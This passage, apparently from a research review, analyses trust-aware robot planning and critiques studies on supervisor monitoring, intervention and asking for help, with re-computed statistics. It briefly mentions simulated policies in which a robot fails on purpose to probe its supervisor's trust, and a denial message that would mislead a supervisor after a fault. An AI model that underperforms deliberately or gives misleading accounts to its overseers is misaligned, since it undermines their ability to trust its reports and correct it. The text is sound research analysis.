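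The result comes from only 21 people, and the reported p-value of 0.02 is for a one-sided test in the opposite direction to the original prediction. A two-sided test would give about 0.04. Still, the framework suggests a plausible reason for the rise. Participants couldn't be sure that the robot would do the job at all until they watched the video.

This conflicts with the meta-MDP's rule that observed surprise never raises trust. If each pick-up and put-down counts as one step and the robot moves two red blocks first, its plan takes 6 steps when the viewer expects 2. That gives an explicability score of −4, so under the rule trust should have stayed the same or fallen.

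However, these participants couldn't stop the robot and had to watch until it succeeded. A supervisor who presses the stop button when surprised never sees the robot succeed. The detour was also only inefficient, whereas most of the optimal routes in Zahedi and Sreedharan's game looked impossible on the supervisor's map, which is a much better reason to step in.

A larger experiment also suggests that the ending matters. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. After the last video, they answered similar questions with no money at stake. Their answers gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very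 confident in the robot). The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. The average score changed as follows:

| First video | Robot never succeeds | Robot then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
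| Bins a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Bins a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

Violette and colleagues found no significant differences among the videos that ended in success. People who saw the robot fail and then succeed bet on it about as readily as people who saw it succeed at once. The evidence for differences between the five failures was weaker, and 42% of those who saw the robot put the flask in the bin thought it had completed the task. A rule that counts every failure equally would miss differences between failures, if they are real.

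These viewers couldn't intervene either. Violette and colleagues point out that a person who saw the robot pick up the stapler might stop it before it had a chance to succeed.

The meta-MDP could account for this by separating runs that the supervisor stops from runs that they watch to the end. At trust level 3 in the four-level example, the supervisor watches 52.3% of tasks, and the optimal plan lowers trust whenever they do. If the supervisor instead let the robot finish in half of those tasks and gained trust when it succeeded, the probability of a rise in trust would go from 0.48 to 0.74, and the probability of a fall would drop from 0.52 to 0.26. This would make the optimal plan much more attractive. No experiment here measured how often a supervisor with a stop button lets a strange plan finish, which is the key number.

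### Whether failures count for more than successes

Many researchers describe trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) seems to show this. Its 30 participants worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and reported how many were left in another. In the fetching task, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 out of 100 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a failure, a drop 1.7 times the size of the rise.

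But trust was higher when the failure came, because the failure followed the success. In the Beta model, a failure weight only about 6% higher than the success weight would produce both the rise and the drop. Even with equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success whenever trust is above 0.5, so a large drop doesn't show that people give failures extra weight.

Chung and Yang (2024) estimated the weights directly in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. In their experiment, 130 people worked with a simulated threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Most updated their trust roughly as the Beta model predicts. "Disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and the trust of "oscillators" swung widely. The values in the last three columns below come from applying the Beta model to each group's average parameter values, with trust on a scale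 from 0 to 100.

| Group | People | $w_s$ | $w_f$ | Starting trust | First success | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 64 | +0.22 | −0.33 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18 | +0.09 | −0.28 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 52 | +0.26 | −0.50 |

The Bayesian group gave failures slightly less weight than successes, but a failure would still move their trust about 1.5 times as far because their trust started above 50 and had more room to fall than to rise. Disbelievers gave failures 15 times as much weight as successes, but the first failure would lower their trust only about three times as far as a success would raise it, because their trust had little room to fall. The figures for oscillators mean little because the model predicts their trust badly.

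Even if failures affect trust more than successes do, trust can still grow, because a reliable robot fails rarely. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives failures 1.5 times the impact of successes. With a robot that is 90% reliable, the total trust lost was 13% of the total gained, close to the 17% expected from reliability and the 1.5 weighting alone. At 30% reliability, the same calculation gives losses of 350% of gains, but the simulation gave 53%. Something else in the simulation must have protected trust, so its results for unreliable robots are a poor guide to how real supervisors would respond.

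Naderi and colleagues also found that trust can recover without a new success. After each failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Neither performance nor counts can explain this recovery, since the robot had done nothing new, but a belief-based rule could if the apology suggests that the robot recognises its mistakes. However, every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing.

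### The first failure and the order of events

The Beta model predicts that early events move trust most. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found a similar pattern among 54 people who solved six puzzles with a robot. The robot made no mistakes in the first puzzle and failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and changed little after the next two. However, participants rated their trust only after the first puzzle and the three with failures, so it may have recovered during the puzzles in between and then fallen again.

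In a study by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot failed by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or not closing its gripper far enough to pick a piece up. Trust did not differ significantly between the group that saw the same failure three times and the group that saw all three kinds. Admitting the failure helped when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, whether it explained and fixed the problem or only said that something might be wrong. Admitting the failure made no significant difference after freezing.

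People considered freezing the mildest failure in the puzzle study, but it caused the second-largest loss of confidence in Violette and colleagues' videos. This is probably because the puzzle robot went on to place its piece, while the robot in the video abandoned its task.

Trust also declined more sharply when the previous failure had been mild rather than severe. Tabatabaei and colleagues think that a severe failure is especially damaging after a mild one because it breaks an expectation of relative stability. Their data don't clearly support this more specific claim, since the interaction between the severities of the two failures was not significant.

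Such an effect would be a problem for the Beta model, in which the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust. With the illustrative weights, the new supervisor's trust goes from 0.60 to 0.47 after one success and one failure, whichever comes first. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, after two further successful videos, people whose first video had ended in failure scored 3.88, and everyone else scored 4.58. This gap could reflect the order of events, but the first group had also seen one fewer success, so the difference in counts could explain it.

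A fair test of whether order affects trust would show people the same events in different orders. Holland and colleagues came close with a colour-identification aid that improved for one group and declined for the other. The two groups trusted it equally, which supports the view that trust depends on the number of successes and failures rather than their order. However, the aid gave many similar answers, and a single dramatic failure by a robot might have a more lasting effect.

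### Differences between people

These differences affect how people supervise, not only how they rate their trust. In Chung and Yang's experiment, disbelievers checked the images themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group. The extra checking didn't significantly improve their detection scores, but it left less time for their other task, and they earned fewer points overall (963 against 1,082). A robot whose model raises a disbeliever's trust by a whole level after each explicable plan would probably switch to the optimal plan too early.

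Recognising disbelievers in advance would help. They had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, both in Chung and Yang's data and in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), which found the same three types. Chung and Yang used seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and extraversion, to predict each person's type with 70% accuracy. But putting everyone in the Bayesian group would be about as accurate, because that group made up 70% of participants. The prediction is useful only if it picks out the minority types, and a test on about 26 people can't establish that with much confidence.

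Age and attitude may also affect trust. Naderi and colleagues found that trust changed most sharply among 18- to 24-year-olds, rising after an apology but soon falling again, while the recovery lasted longer among people aged 25 to 30. The five participants with the most positive attitudes to robots lost little trust after a failure. Each age group had only 8 to 12 people, so these patterns are too weak a basis for setting a robot's behaviour by its supervisor's age, but larger experiments could test them.

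Ratings from a supervisor's first few tasks may be a better guide. In Guo and Yang's data, the model's average error was 0.076 when it started with 5 ratings from a new person and 0.068 when it started with 40, if the person kept rating every tenth trial.

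## Planning when the robot cannot see the supervisor's trust

To use the meta-MDP, the robot must know the supervisor's trust level before each task. Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a short questionnaire, but a supervisor with other work is unlikely to fill one in after every delivery. The robot could instead infer trust from what the supervisor does, such as watching it, stopping it or leaving it alone.

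### Inferring trust from behaviour

Suppose a robot considers all four trust levels equally likely and can tell whether the supervisor watched the last task. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each level by the chance that a supervisor at that level would have behaved this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the monitoring rates from the grid-map game, this gives:

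| Trust level | Monitoring rate | Probability at the start | After the supervisor watches | After the supervisor doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.721 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.523 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

A single observation can change the robot's choice of plan. In the coffee run, the explicable plan has a cost of 12, the optimal plan 6 and a stopped run 17. For one task alone, the optimal plan is better if the chance that the supervisor watches is below 6/11, or about 55%. Averaged over the robot's belief, that chance starts at 53%, then rises to 59% if the supervisor watches once or falls to 46% if they don't. The robot should therefore switch to the explicable plan if the supervisor watched and keep the optimal plan if they didn't.

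Finding the exact trust level takes much longer. If trust stayed fixed, the robot would need only 4 or 5 tasks on average to tell level 1 from level 4 at odds of ten to one. It would need about 12 to separate levels 3 and 4, and about 85 to separate levels 2 and 3, whose monitoring rates are close together. Few supervisors would keep the same level of trust for 85 tasks. But confusing levels 2 and 3 does little harm if the task is the same at both, because similar monitoring rates lead to similar costs.

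The robot also has to update its belief after each task, using a rule for how trust changes. Under the meta-MDP's rule, an explicable plan always raises trust by one level. After three such plans, the robot would be certain that its supervisor was at the top level, even if they had watched every minute. With a more cautious rule, the supervisor's behaviour affects this belief more. If a success raises trust by one level with probability 0.21, the figure from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, the probability of the top level is 0.46 after one unwatched task and 0.16 after a watched one.

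OPTIMo, Xu and Dudek's early estimator, represents trust as a single number and maintains a probability distribution over it. Chen and colleagues also represented trust as a single number and made it part of a planning problem.

### The trust-POMDP

In the table-clearing task, a robot has to remove three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step it reaches for one object, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. The team's points depend on the object:

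| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust, which is hidden and ranges from 1 to 7. The five objects can be present or absent in 32 ways. With seven trust levels, that makes 224 states.

Chen and colleagues learned two things from data. The first was how trust changes. If trust is $\theta$, its average value after the next event is $\alpha\theta+\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. The second was how likely the person is to let the robot continue. The person's estimate $b$ that the robot will succeed with a given object depends on trust, and their choice depends on that estimate and the points at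 stake:

$$b=S(\gamma\theta+\eta),\qquad P(\text{let it continue})=S\big(b\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big).$$

Here $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and each object has its own $\gamma$ and $\eta$. A person who gives the robot a 90% chance of moving the glass safely lets it try with probability 0.86. At 75% this falls to 0.50, and at 50% to 0.05. Failing with a bottle carries no penalty, so even a person who gives the robot a 50% chance of success lets it try with probability 0.62. Under the printed formula, people who are certain of success still intervene on 27% of bottles, so the formula may be missing a scaling factor.

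The data came from 222 online participants who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. In one session the robot always succeeded, and in the other it often failed. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while an intervention left it the same or slightly lower.

Chen and colleagues computed a policy from this model with SARSOP, an approximate solver that concentrates on the beliefs a robot is likely to reach if it makes good decisions. Under this policy, the robot chooses the next object based on what is left on the table and its current belief about the supervisor's trust.

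Two experiments compared this robot with a "myopic" one, whose model gave each object a fixed chance of intervention. Both robots always succeeded, and neither saw the participants' trust ratings. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
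| Fall in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| p-value for the difference in points | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The trust-POMDP teams earned significantly more points in both experiments, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Based on the reported statistics, the choice of robot accounts for about 4% of the variation in points in the online experiment and 38% in the real-robot experiment, which had only ten people in each group.

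### What the estimate of trust contributed

These results don't show that estimating trust was responsible for the gain. The model of intervention fitted people's choices only slightly better with trust than without it (log-likelihood −153.37 versus −156.40). The version with trust has at least three more parameters, since it replaces one fixed estimate per object with a $\gamma$ and an $\eta$. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should add at least 1 to the log-likelihood, so an improvement of 3.03 for three parameters is only just enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between people.

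Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups either, although the trust-POMDP group intervened less. Chen and colleagues attribute this to early successes affecting trust more than later ones. Participants who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust in it, which offset the effect of the extra interventions.

An average over the whole task also hides the critical moment, when the robot reaches for the glass. By then, the trust-POMDP robot's partner had had four chances to see it work, while the myopic robot's partner had had none. A robot that always took the least risky objects first would have had the same advantage without estimating trust. Neither experiment included such a robot, so the order of the objects could explain the whole gain.

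The baseline's order was also close to arbitrary. In the myopic robot's model, the order matters only because the discount factor of 0.99 makes early points worth slightly more. If nobody intervened, the discounted total would be 7.89 with the glass first and 7.79 with the glass last. A designer who knew nothing about trust could have put the bottles first and lost only about 0.1 points.

The model does more than a fixed rule when the robot is unreliable. In simulations where the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time, the best policy was to reach for the glass first, while the person was still likely to step in. In another version, the robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it, and its next moves, which could include failing on purpose, depended on the person's response. A fixed order can't adapt to that response, but these policies were never tested with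 people.

### Asking for help

A robot that expects its supervisor to step in can also ask for help. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies this choice with the simulated object-collecting robot described earlier. The team earns 3 points if the robot collects an object alone, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the supervisor interrupts, and loses 4 if the robot fails. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with simple objects and 75% with complex ones, which have an obstacle in the way.

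Mangalindan and colleagues model trust as a hidden state that is either high or low, and estimate how supervisors act in each state from the behaviour of 33 people. With complex objects, supervisors let the robot continue 94% of the time in the high state and 43% in the low one. The researchers then compared the hidden state with trust ratings that they hadn't used to fit the model. The estimated probability of the high state generally rose with the ratings, which gives some reason to call the hidden state trust.

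Under the best policy, the robot never asked for help with simple objects, and asked for help with complex ones unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. A robot that considered only the current object would use almost the same threshold. If the supervisor doesn't interrupt, trying a complex object is worth $0.75\times3-0.25\times4=1.25$ points on average. Interruptions lower this to 1.175 points at high trust and 0.54 at low trust. Asking is worth 1 point, so trying is better when the probability of high trust is above 0.725. Planning ahead therefore changed little here, and the benefit had to come from tracking trust.

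The threshold depends on imprecise estimates. The 43% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and moving it by that much in either direction would put the one-object threshold at 0.61 or 0.79. The estimated probability that asking for help with a complex object moves a supervisor from low to high trust is 0.13, but its standard error is 0.17, so the effect could easily be zero.

The printed belief update also fails to use the supervisor's response as evidence about trust. Suppose the robot gives high trust a probability of 0.82, the model's starting value, and the supervisor then interrupts it on a complex object. Interruptions are much more common at low trust, so Bayes' rule cuts the probability to 0.32. The effect of the bad experience on trust then lowers it to 0.30. The printed update includes only the effect of the experience, which gives 0.57. A robot using it would start attempting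 complex objects again after about four requests for help instead of seven.

In the test, 18 people worked with the trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score over 40 objects was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, a significant difference, and people reported more trust after working with the trust-aware robot. The 84 is surprisingly high, because even a robot that nobody interrupted would average about 81 at the success rates from the first experiment. Luck or well-timed interruptions probably helped. Never asking for help was also only slightly better than asking in the comparison robot's model, where trying a complex object was worth 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. A robot that always asked for help with complex objects would have been an equally reasonable baseline.

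### A supervisor with a second task

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), supervisors had a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball while the robot collected objects. The model was trained on data from 11 people and has two hidden quantities, the supervisor's trust in the robot and engagement in the ball task.

Engagement affected interruptions more than trust did. With a complex object, trust of 5 and engagement of 8, the model gives an 82% chance that the supervisor lets the robot continue. Raising trust by four points increases this to 91%, while lowering engagement by four points reduces it to 48%. This supports letting the monitoring rate depend on workload as well as trust.

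The robot estimates trust and engagement with a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about both, uses the model to predict how each one will change, and gives more weight to those that best predict what the supervisor does. It then plans five objects ahead, carries out only the first decision and plans again. It asks for help with complex objects unless trust and engagement are both high.

In the evaluation, five people interrupted this robot 16 times and a robot that never asked for help 23 times. A supervisor can't interrupt a robot that has already asked for help, so some of the reduction is automatic. The median scores were 65.75 for this robot and 57 for the other, but with so few people the difference may not be reliable.

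### Help and explanations in recent models

Recent work suggests that a robot can learn when to ask for help without representing trust. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used data from the tunnel experiment with novice and experienced operators. Their neural network compresses the robot's recent history into a set of numbers that serves as an implicit belief. It uses these numbers to estimate the long-term value of asking for help and of continuing alone. It also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much progress would follow an intervention.

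Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked its labels for objects in photographs. Each person had one session without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
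|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and less workload than either alternative, but trust did not differ significantly. A robot can therefore become easier to supervise without a measurable change in how much people trust it.

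Jiang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison only in simulation, not on the real robot. They tested a simple rule under which the robot asked for help when the network predicted little progress alone and some benefit from an intervention. This rule achieved nearly 60% of the learned policy's gain in area over the fixed rule, so much of the benefit came from good predictions and a smaller part from learning the long-term value of each request.

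A belief about trust can also help a robot decide what to say after a failure. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, 16 people repeatedly chose between sending a robot to deliver medicine and driving it themselves. After a failure, a short explanation preserved high trust with probability 0.83 but never restored low trust. A long explanation preserved high trust with probability 0.74 and restored low trust with probability 0.10. If the only aim is high trust afterward, the long explanation is better when the probability of high trust before the message is below about 0.53, and the short one is better above that. A denial preserved high trust with probability 0.88, but it would mislead the supervisor if the robot was at fault. No one has yet tested a planner that chooses between these messages.

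The labels "high" and "low" aren't comparable between such models, because each model's two states are fitted to one group's behaviour in one task. The chance of low trust at the start is 94% in the delivery model, while the chance of high trust at the start is 82% in the object-collecting model. A robot that moved from collecting objects to delivering medicine would need a new model, even if its supervisor stayed the same.

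### Writing requirements on trust into the task

In the models so far, trust matters only because it affects the team's points. A designer may also want to require a certain level of trust, for example at the end of a car journey. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Pian Yu and colleagues, lets the designer do this for an automated car in a town with 12 intersections. The car may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver can take over. The planner chooses the car's route using a model of trust and takeovers from an earlier online study of 100 people.

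Yu and colleagues write the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in what order. For one journey, the requirements are:

- visit intersections G, J and L in that order
- never let trust fall to level 1, the lowest of seven
- on reaching L, give a probability of at least 0.5 to trust of 6 or 7

The formula for this journey is

$$(\neg\text{Low})\;\mathsf{U}\;\Diamond\big(G\wedge\Diamond(J\wedge\Diamond(L\wedge\text{High}))\big),$$

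where $\neg$ means "not", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of which requirements the car has met so far. The planner combines the automaton's state with the car's position and its belief about trust. It then looks for the policy most likely to reach a state in which the car has met every requirement.

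The printed formula doesn't enforce the second requirement. "A until B" requires A to hold only until B becomes true. Here B begins with "eventually", so it is already true at the start of any journey that will visit the three intersections and end with high trust. The printed definition of low trust also requires the probability of level 1 to exceed 1, which is impossible. Replacing each "eventually" with its own "until" condition and correcting the threshold would enforce the requirement throughout the journey. If the program used the formula as printed, the computed probabilities cover only the route and the final trust level.

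Those probabilities were 0.8357 for this journey and 0.7288 for a second one. In a driving simulator, 18 of 21 drivers' journeys (86%) met the first set of requirements and 17 of 21 (81%) met the second. These results are compatible with the model but don't test it closely, because with 21 drivers, a true rate anywhere between about 64% and 97% could plausibly produce 18 successes.

The drivers also took the shortest route for each journey. Across both journeys, 85% of the trust-aware drives met the requirements, compared with 77.5% of the shortest-route drives, and average trust was 4.60 out of 7, compared with 4.39. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either difference. The percentages don't fit 42 drives of each kind, because 35 successes out of 42 would be 83% and 36 would be 86%. They fit 40 drives of each kind, which would make the gap only three successful drives.

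The third requirement concerns the car's belief about the driver's trust, which may be wrong. The car could meet the requirement even if the driver finished the journey distrustful, as long as its model predicted high trust. This makes the accuracy of the trust model more important than in the table-clearing task, where a wrong estimate would at least show up as lost points.

### One joint model or a separate trust layer

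When trust is hidden, a joint model needs even more computation. If a planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, a belief over four trust levels has 286 possible values and a belief over seven has 8,008. The car can be in 36 positions, counting the direction it enters each intersection from, so with seven trust levels there are more than 288,000 combinations of position and belief before the planner adds the automaton. Solvers such as SARSOP avoid most of them by ignoring beliefs that the robot is unlikely to reach. Even so, Mangalindan and colleagues note that data and computation requirements limit most models of this type to two levels of trust.

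Another way to save computation is to plan only from the current belief. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, do this by sampling possible futures, and their simulations included a task with more than 10 billion states. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* uses about a thousand particles to track another driver's strategy and beliefs about the robot, but plans ahead using only the particles' averages. It takes about 0.11 seconds per step. However, a planner that treats its average guess as the truth assigns no value to learning more about the person, so it would have no reason to reach for the can first to find out how much its partner trusted it.

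| | Hidden from the robot | What the robot chooses | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | trust, 7 levels | next object | in advance, for likely beliefs |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | trust, 2 levels | try or ask for help | in advance, for rounded beliefs |
| Mangalindan and Srivastava | trust and engagement | try or ask for help | five objects ahead, from averages |
| Yu and colleagues | trust, 7 levels | next road | in advance, for likely beliefs |
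| Lee and colleagues | the person's goal, abilities and view of the robot | next item | from sampled futures |
| *BAIT* | a driver's strategy and beliefs | the car's movements | five steps ahead, from averages |

Joint models let the robot react to the supervisor during a task. They can also put objects in an order that builds trust or require trust at a particular place. Lee and colleagues replace the single trust number with separate expectations about the robot's abilities. In their shopping task, the robot can't pick up small sweets but picks a good cup 80% of the time, and the person may be wrong about both. The robot earns a bonus when the person's expectations match its real abilities. If the person thinks it picks a good cup half the time, the expected and real distributions overlap by $0.5+0.2=0.7$, whereas a correct expectation would give 1. The robot can correct a mistaken expectation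 by hovering over the sweets to show that it can't lift them.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 28 people and later excluded 4. Teams with this robot earned more in the last three of five rounds than teams with a robot that ignored abilities, and they reported more trust at the end. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting people's expectations, because this robot also learned what its partner could do.

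The meta-MDP represents the plan that the supervisor expects, but none of the six planners does. Chen and colleagues count a success with the glass the same whatever path the arm takes. Yu and colleagues consider how the car handles an incident but not whether its route looks sensible.

A trust layer could handle hidden trust without becoming a joint model. It would keep a belief over the four trust levels, use it to average the cost of each kind of plan across those levels, and update it after each task according to whether the supervisor watched and whether they stopped the robot. With probabilities rounded to tenths, there would be only 286 possible beliefs, and the task planner would stay the same. But the designer would first have to separate tasks from trust levels, or the robot could infer its supervisor's trust from the task it received. Real supervisors are less consistent, but assigning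 harder work would still be useful evidence of trust.

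## How two-level control is tested with people

Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the meta-MDP in the grid-map game. They recruited 79 students, mostly from computer science and engineering, and assigned each one to a robot:

- a trust-aware robot, with explicable plans at trust levels 1 and 2 and optimal plans at levels 3 and 4
- a robot that always followed the explicable plan
- a robot that always followed the optimal plan
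- a robot that picked one of the two plans at random each round

In each of the ten rounds, participants chose either to label images or to watch the robot. Those who watched clicked through the robot's plan one step at a time and could stop it at any step. A success earned participants 200 points if they had labelled images and 100 if they had watched. Stopping the robot earned 50 points.

After every round, participants learned whether the robot had reached its goal. They then answered the four trust questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions come from a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir. The average of the four answers, divided by 10, was the trust score, which determined the robot's next task.

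Participants had little money at stake. They received $10 plus, according to their instructions, one cent for every ten points, up to $2. (The paper's main text gives one cent per point, which would have paid a perfect player $20.) At the rate in the instructions, a participant who looked away earned an extra 10 cents if the robot succeeded, but if it failed, they earned 15 cents less than if they had watched and stopped it.

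### Results for trust and cost

The last column of this table gives the average change in trust between the first and last rounds, divided by the standard deviation of that change.

| Robot | Recruited | Analysed | Trust in last round | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | +0.84 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | graph only | +1.59 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
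| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

In the last round, participants trusted the trust-aware robot significantly more than the random one (one-tailed p = 0.032) and the always-optimal one (p = 0.0008). Trust also grew significantly more with the trust-aware robot than with the random one. The same comparison with the always-optimal robot gave p = 0.096, or 0.043 after Zahedi and Sreedharan removed one possible outlier.

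The total cost was the cost of the robot's plans plus the minutes the participant spent watching. It averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-explicable one.

Trust grew faster with the always-explicable robot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.149). Zahedi and Sreedharan take this to suggest that the two robots build trust about equally well, but a study of 28 people is too small to show that. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in favour of the always-explicable robot, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.4. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 46 people per group.

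They also expected trust in the trust-aware robot to catch up over more rounds, but their model implies that it wouldn't. With the monitoring rates from the game, a supervisor of the trust-aware robot would spend about 57% of tasks at the highest trust level in the long run, because the robot's optimal plans keep reducing that trust somewhat. A supervisor of the always-explicable robot would reach the highest level and stay there.

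### Who remained in the analysis

Zahedi and Sreedharan dropped everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because these people hadn't seen enough of the robot's behaviour. They don't say how many remained, but the published statistics reveal it. When a test compares the same people at two times, dividing $t$ by the effect size and squaring the result gives the number of people. For the trust-aware group,

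$$\left(\frac{3.55}{0.84}\right)^2\approx 17.9,$$

so the group had 18 people. The same calculation gives the other group sizes in the table, and the degrees of freedom in the paper's other tests agree with them. In total, 52 people remained and 27 dropped out of the analysis.

This rule selects people by the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain. At the monitoring rates from the game, someone who stayed at the highest trust level for all ten rounds would have an 81% chance of watching three times or fewer, compared with less than 1% for someone at the lowest level. The rule therefore mainly removes the most trusting supervisors, whose behaviour is the best evidence that a robot has made watching unnecessary.

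The exclusion removed almost half the participants in the always-explicable and random groups, and about a quarter in the other two. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3). But if explicable plans had persuaded people to stop watching, the exclusion would have hidden some of the plans' success.

A better approach is to report the results both with and without the excluded people, as Heron and Lau (2026) did in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their pilot study, 29 people solved puzzles with a talking robot. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation, and the other mostly answered questions. They excluded five sessions in which speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of exchanges.

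| Advantage of the responsive robot, in points out of 100 | 24 people | All 29 people |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced trust | 15.0 (7.3 to 22.2) | 7.2 (−2.0 to 16.7) |
| Perceived trust | 12.8 (3.0 to 22.1) | 7.0 (−1.8 to 15.7) |

With all participants included, the estimated benefit fell by roughly half, and both 95% intervals included zero. Heron and Lau warn that the robot's style may have affected whether communication broke down, so excluding participants for whom it did may have inflated the effect. The grid-map study has the same problem, and it doesn't report results with everyone included.

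### The cost result

Zahedi and Sreedharan report $t=9.63$ for the difference in cost, which doesn't follow from their other figures. They give a mean cost of 3,170 (SD 4,045) for the always-explicable robot, with 10 people, and 156 (SD 41) for the trust-aware one, with 18. Those figures give a $t$ of about 3.2, or 2.4 if the test allows for unequal variances. Treating every round as a separate observation comes closer, at about 10, but no single round could have cost 3,170.

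The more likely mistake is in the larger standard deviation. A round cost at most about 503 (500 for the longest route and 3 for watching it), so nobody's total could exceed 5,030. Ten totals in that range with a mean of 3,170 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2,600. Calculating a standard deviation involves dividing the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of people minus one, then taking the square root. If the paper skipped the division, the printed figure is three times too large. The correct figure would be 1,348, which gives a $t$ of 9.63. The test was therefore probably right, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

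Almost all of the difference comes from the fourth task, where the explicable route costs 500 and the optimal one 19. Participants with the always-explicable robot had an average total of 3,170, which means they spent about six of their ten rounds on this task. If the explicable route in the fourth task had cost twice as much as the optimal one, as in the second and third tasks, their total would have been about 300. The trust-aware robot would still have done better, but by a factor of about two instead of twenty.

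The design also penalised the always-explicable robot for earning trust, because a high trust score led to the fourth task, where this robot had to take the route that cost 500.

Zahedi and Sreedharan report that the trust-aware robot had a significantly lower total cost than the always-explicable and random robots, but they don't report a test comparing its cost with that of the always-optimal robot. The always-optimal robot may well have had the lowest total. Its routes were the shortest, its low trust scores kept it on easier tasks, and a stopped run adds less to the total than a finished one unless there is a penalty for the unmet goal.

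The participants' points would have been a useful second measure, since they reflect successes, stops and time spent watching. Participants would probably have scored higher with the always-explicable robot, because the scoring ignores route length. If people who watch an optimal plan always stop it, the expected score per round at the highest trust level is 177 points with the explicable plan and 165 with the optimal one. At the lowest level, the scores are 128 and 92. The trust-aware robot saves effort, but the game gave its supervisor no reason to value that saving, so whether the robot improves "team performance" depends on who bears the burden of its effort.

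### Comparing the trust rule with the results

The experiment also allows a test that Zahedi and Sreedharan don't report. The meta-MDP's transition rule and the monitoring rates together predict how much people will trust each robot in the long run. The predictions below score each trust level at its midpoint and assume that watching an optimal plan always lowers trust by one level.

| Robot | Predicted trust | Trust in last round |
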